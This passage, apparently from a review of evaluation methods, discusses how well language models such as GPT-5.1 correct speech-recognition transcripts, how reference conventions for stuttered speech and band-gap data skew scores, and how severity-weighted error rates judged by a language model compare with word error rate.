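GPT-4o-mini also improved the transcripts and did at least about as well as the trigram model on the unpublished set. The Qwen models achieved little because they seldom changed anything. On the public set, the fine-tuned version left 97.3% of sentences unchanged.

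GPT-5.1 beat the oracle on both sets. In one sentence from the public set, meaning "There were only about twenty people at the information evening", the speaker said "mar" (only), but all five candidates had "mat", "moat" or "hat". GPT-5.1 wrote "mar". When GPT-5.1 had to choose one of the five candidates rather than write its own text, its error rate on the public set was 12.1%.

A model could beat the oracle on public text because it knows the language or because it remembers the sentence. Memory is a very unlikely explanation on the unpublished text, where GPT-5.1 beat the oracle by a wider margin. GPT-5.1 removed about a third of the errors on each set and made similar kinds of changes across the sets, as the counts of individual errors show.

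| | Public set | Unpublished set |
|---|---|---|
| Errors fixed | 1,751 of 3,866 (45%) | 1,129 of 2,627 (43%) |
| New errors | 422 | 222 |

The study is good evidence that GPT-5.1 can correct Frisian it has not seen. It can't rule out that memorization helped on the public set, because the two sets differ in speakers, subject matter and starting error rate. The unpublished set also has only about 200 different sentences. Both GPT-5.1 figures come from the best of five prompts, but the gains are too large for that choice to explain them.

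### References with other conventions

Even an unseen test can mislead if its reference transcript follows a different convention from the output. Suppose a person who stutters says "and I got I I got it", and the recogniser writes exactly that. A *verbatim* reference, which a speech therapist needs, keeps all seven words, while an *intended* reference, which someone dictating an article wants, has only "and I got it". If a corrector deletes the repetitions, the word error rate rises from zero to 43% against the verbatim reference but falls from 75% to zero against the intended one.

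Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki (2026), in *What Counts as an Error?*, scored 11 recognisers on 3,430 samples of stuttered speech against both intended and verbatim references. Nvidia's Canary had the lowest error rate on intended words (13.85%) and the second lowest on verbatim words (21.95%). Another Nvidia model had the lowest error rate on verbatim words (17.20%) but ranked fifth on intended words (27.43%). Recognisers that use the words they have already written to predict the next one tended to do better on intended speech, probably because context helps them smooth over repetitions.

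Spelling conventions have a similar effect, as the split compounds in the medical dictation showed. Conventions also matter outside speech. *Grounded verification* checked models' figures for band gaps, an electrical property of materials, against a database of calculated values. It flagged 116 figures as errors, but 107 were correct experimental measurements, which tend to be higher than the calculated values. A corrector that followed the database would have replaced these correct figures with wrong ones, and a test using the same database would have counted the replacements as repairs.

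### Weighing errors by their effect on meaning

The word error rate gives a missing "not" the same weight as an extra "uh". *SMART* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a recorded talk in which the speaker said "you have not changed the story". One recogniser dropped "not", which reversed the meaning, and had an error rate of 8.33% on the full sentence. Another kept "not" but added "Uh, well" at the start, and had a higher error rate of 16.67%.

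Their alternative first groups the differences between a transcript and its reference into short segments. A language model answers a fixed set of questions about each segment, with ten sentences of context on either side, and fixed rules use the answers to classify whether the error affects the meaning. The severity-weighted rate counts only errors in segments judged to affect the meaning. In the example, the rate is 8.33% for the missing "not" and zero for the fillers.

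Ordinary and severity-weighted error rates can rank systems differently. In one comparison, a Qwen recogniser had a lower ordinary error rate than ByteDance's Doubao (9.64% against 11.13%) but a slightly higher severity-weighted rate (3.60% against 3.42%). For a corrector, the severity-weighted rate would reveal an edit that fixes two filler words but reverses the meaning of a sentence.

The verdicts are sometimes wrong. Five people labelled a sample of segments, and the method found 83% of the errors that most of them considered serious. Of the errors the method classified as serious, 86% were also considered serious by most of the labellers. The corresponding figures were 73% and 76% when the same language model gave a verdict without the fixed questions. Measures of overall similarity were much worse at identifying serious errors. Toyin and colleagues found that one such measure, BERTScore,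 gave "your your bullet" a score of 0.84 out of 1 as a transcript of "you're a bully".

A model that judges corrections may also share the corrector's preferences, as GPT-4 did when it gave a perfect score to its own mistranslation about the mice. Gu and colleagues used one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, both to correct transcripts and to judge which remaining errors were serious. Adding a set of questions to guide the corrector lowered the severity-weighted error rate on classroom recordings from 6.96% to 5.31%. The judge could see the reference, which limits how much it could favour its own corrections. The ordinary error rate, which involves no judge, also fell, from 10.43% to 9.58%. These results support a real improvement, but the claim that the corrector was especially good at fixing serious errors still depends on the shared model's judgments. People could test that claim by marking a sample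 of the edits without knowing which version was the corrected one.
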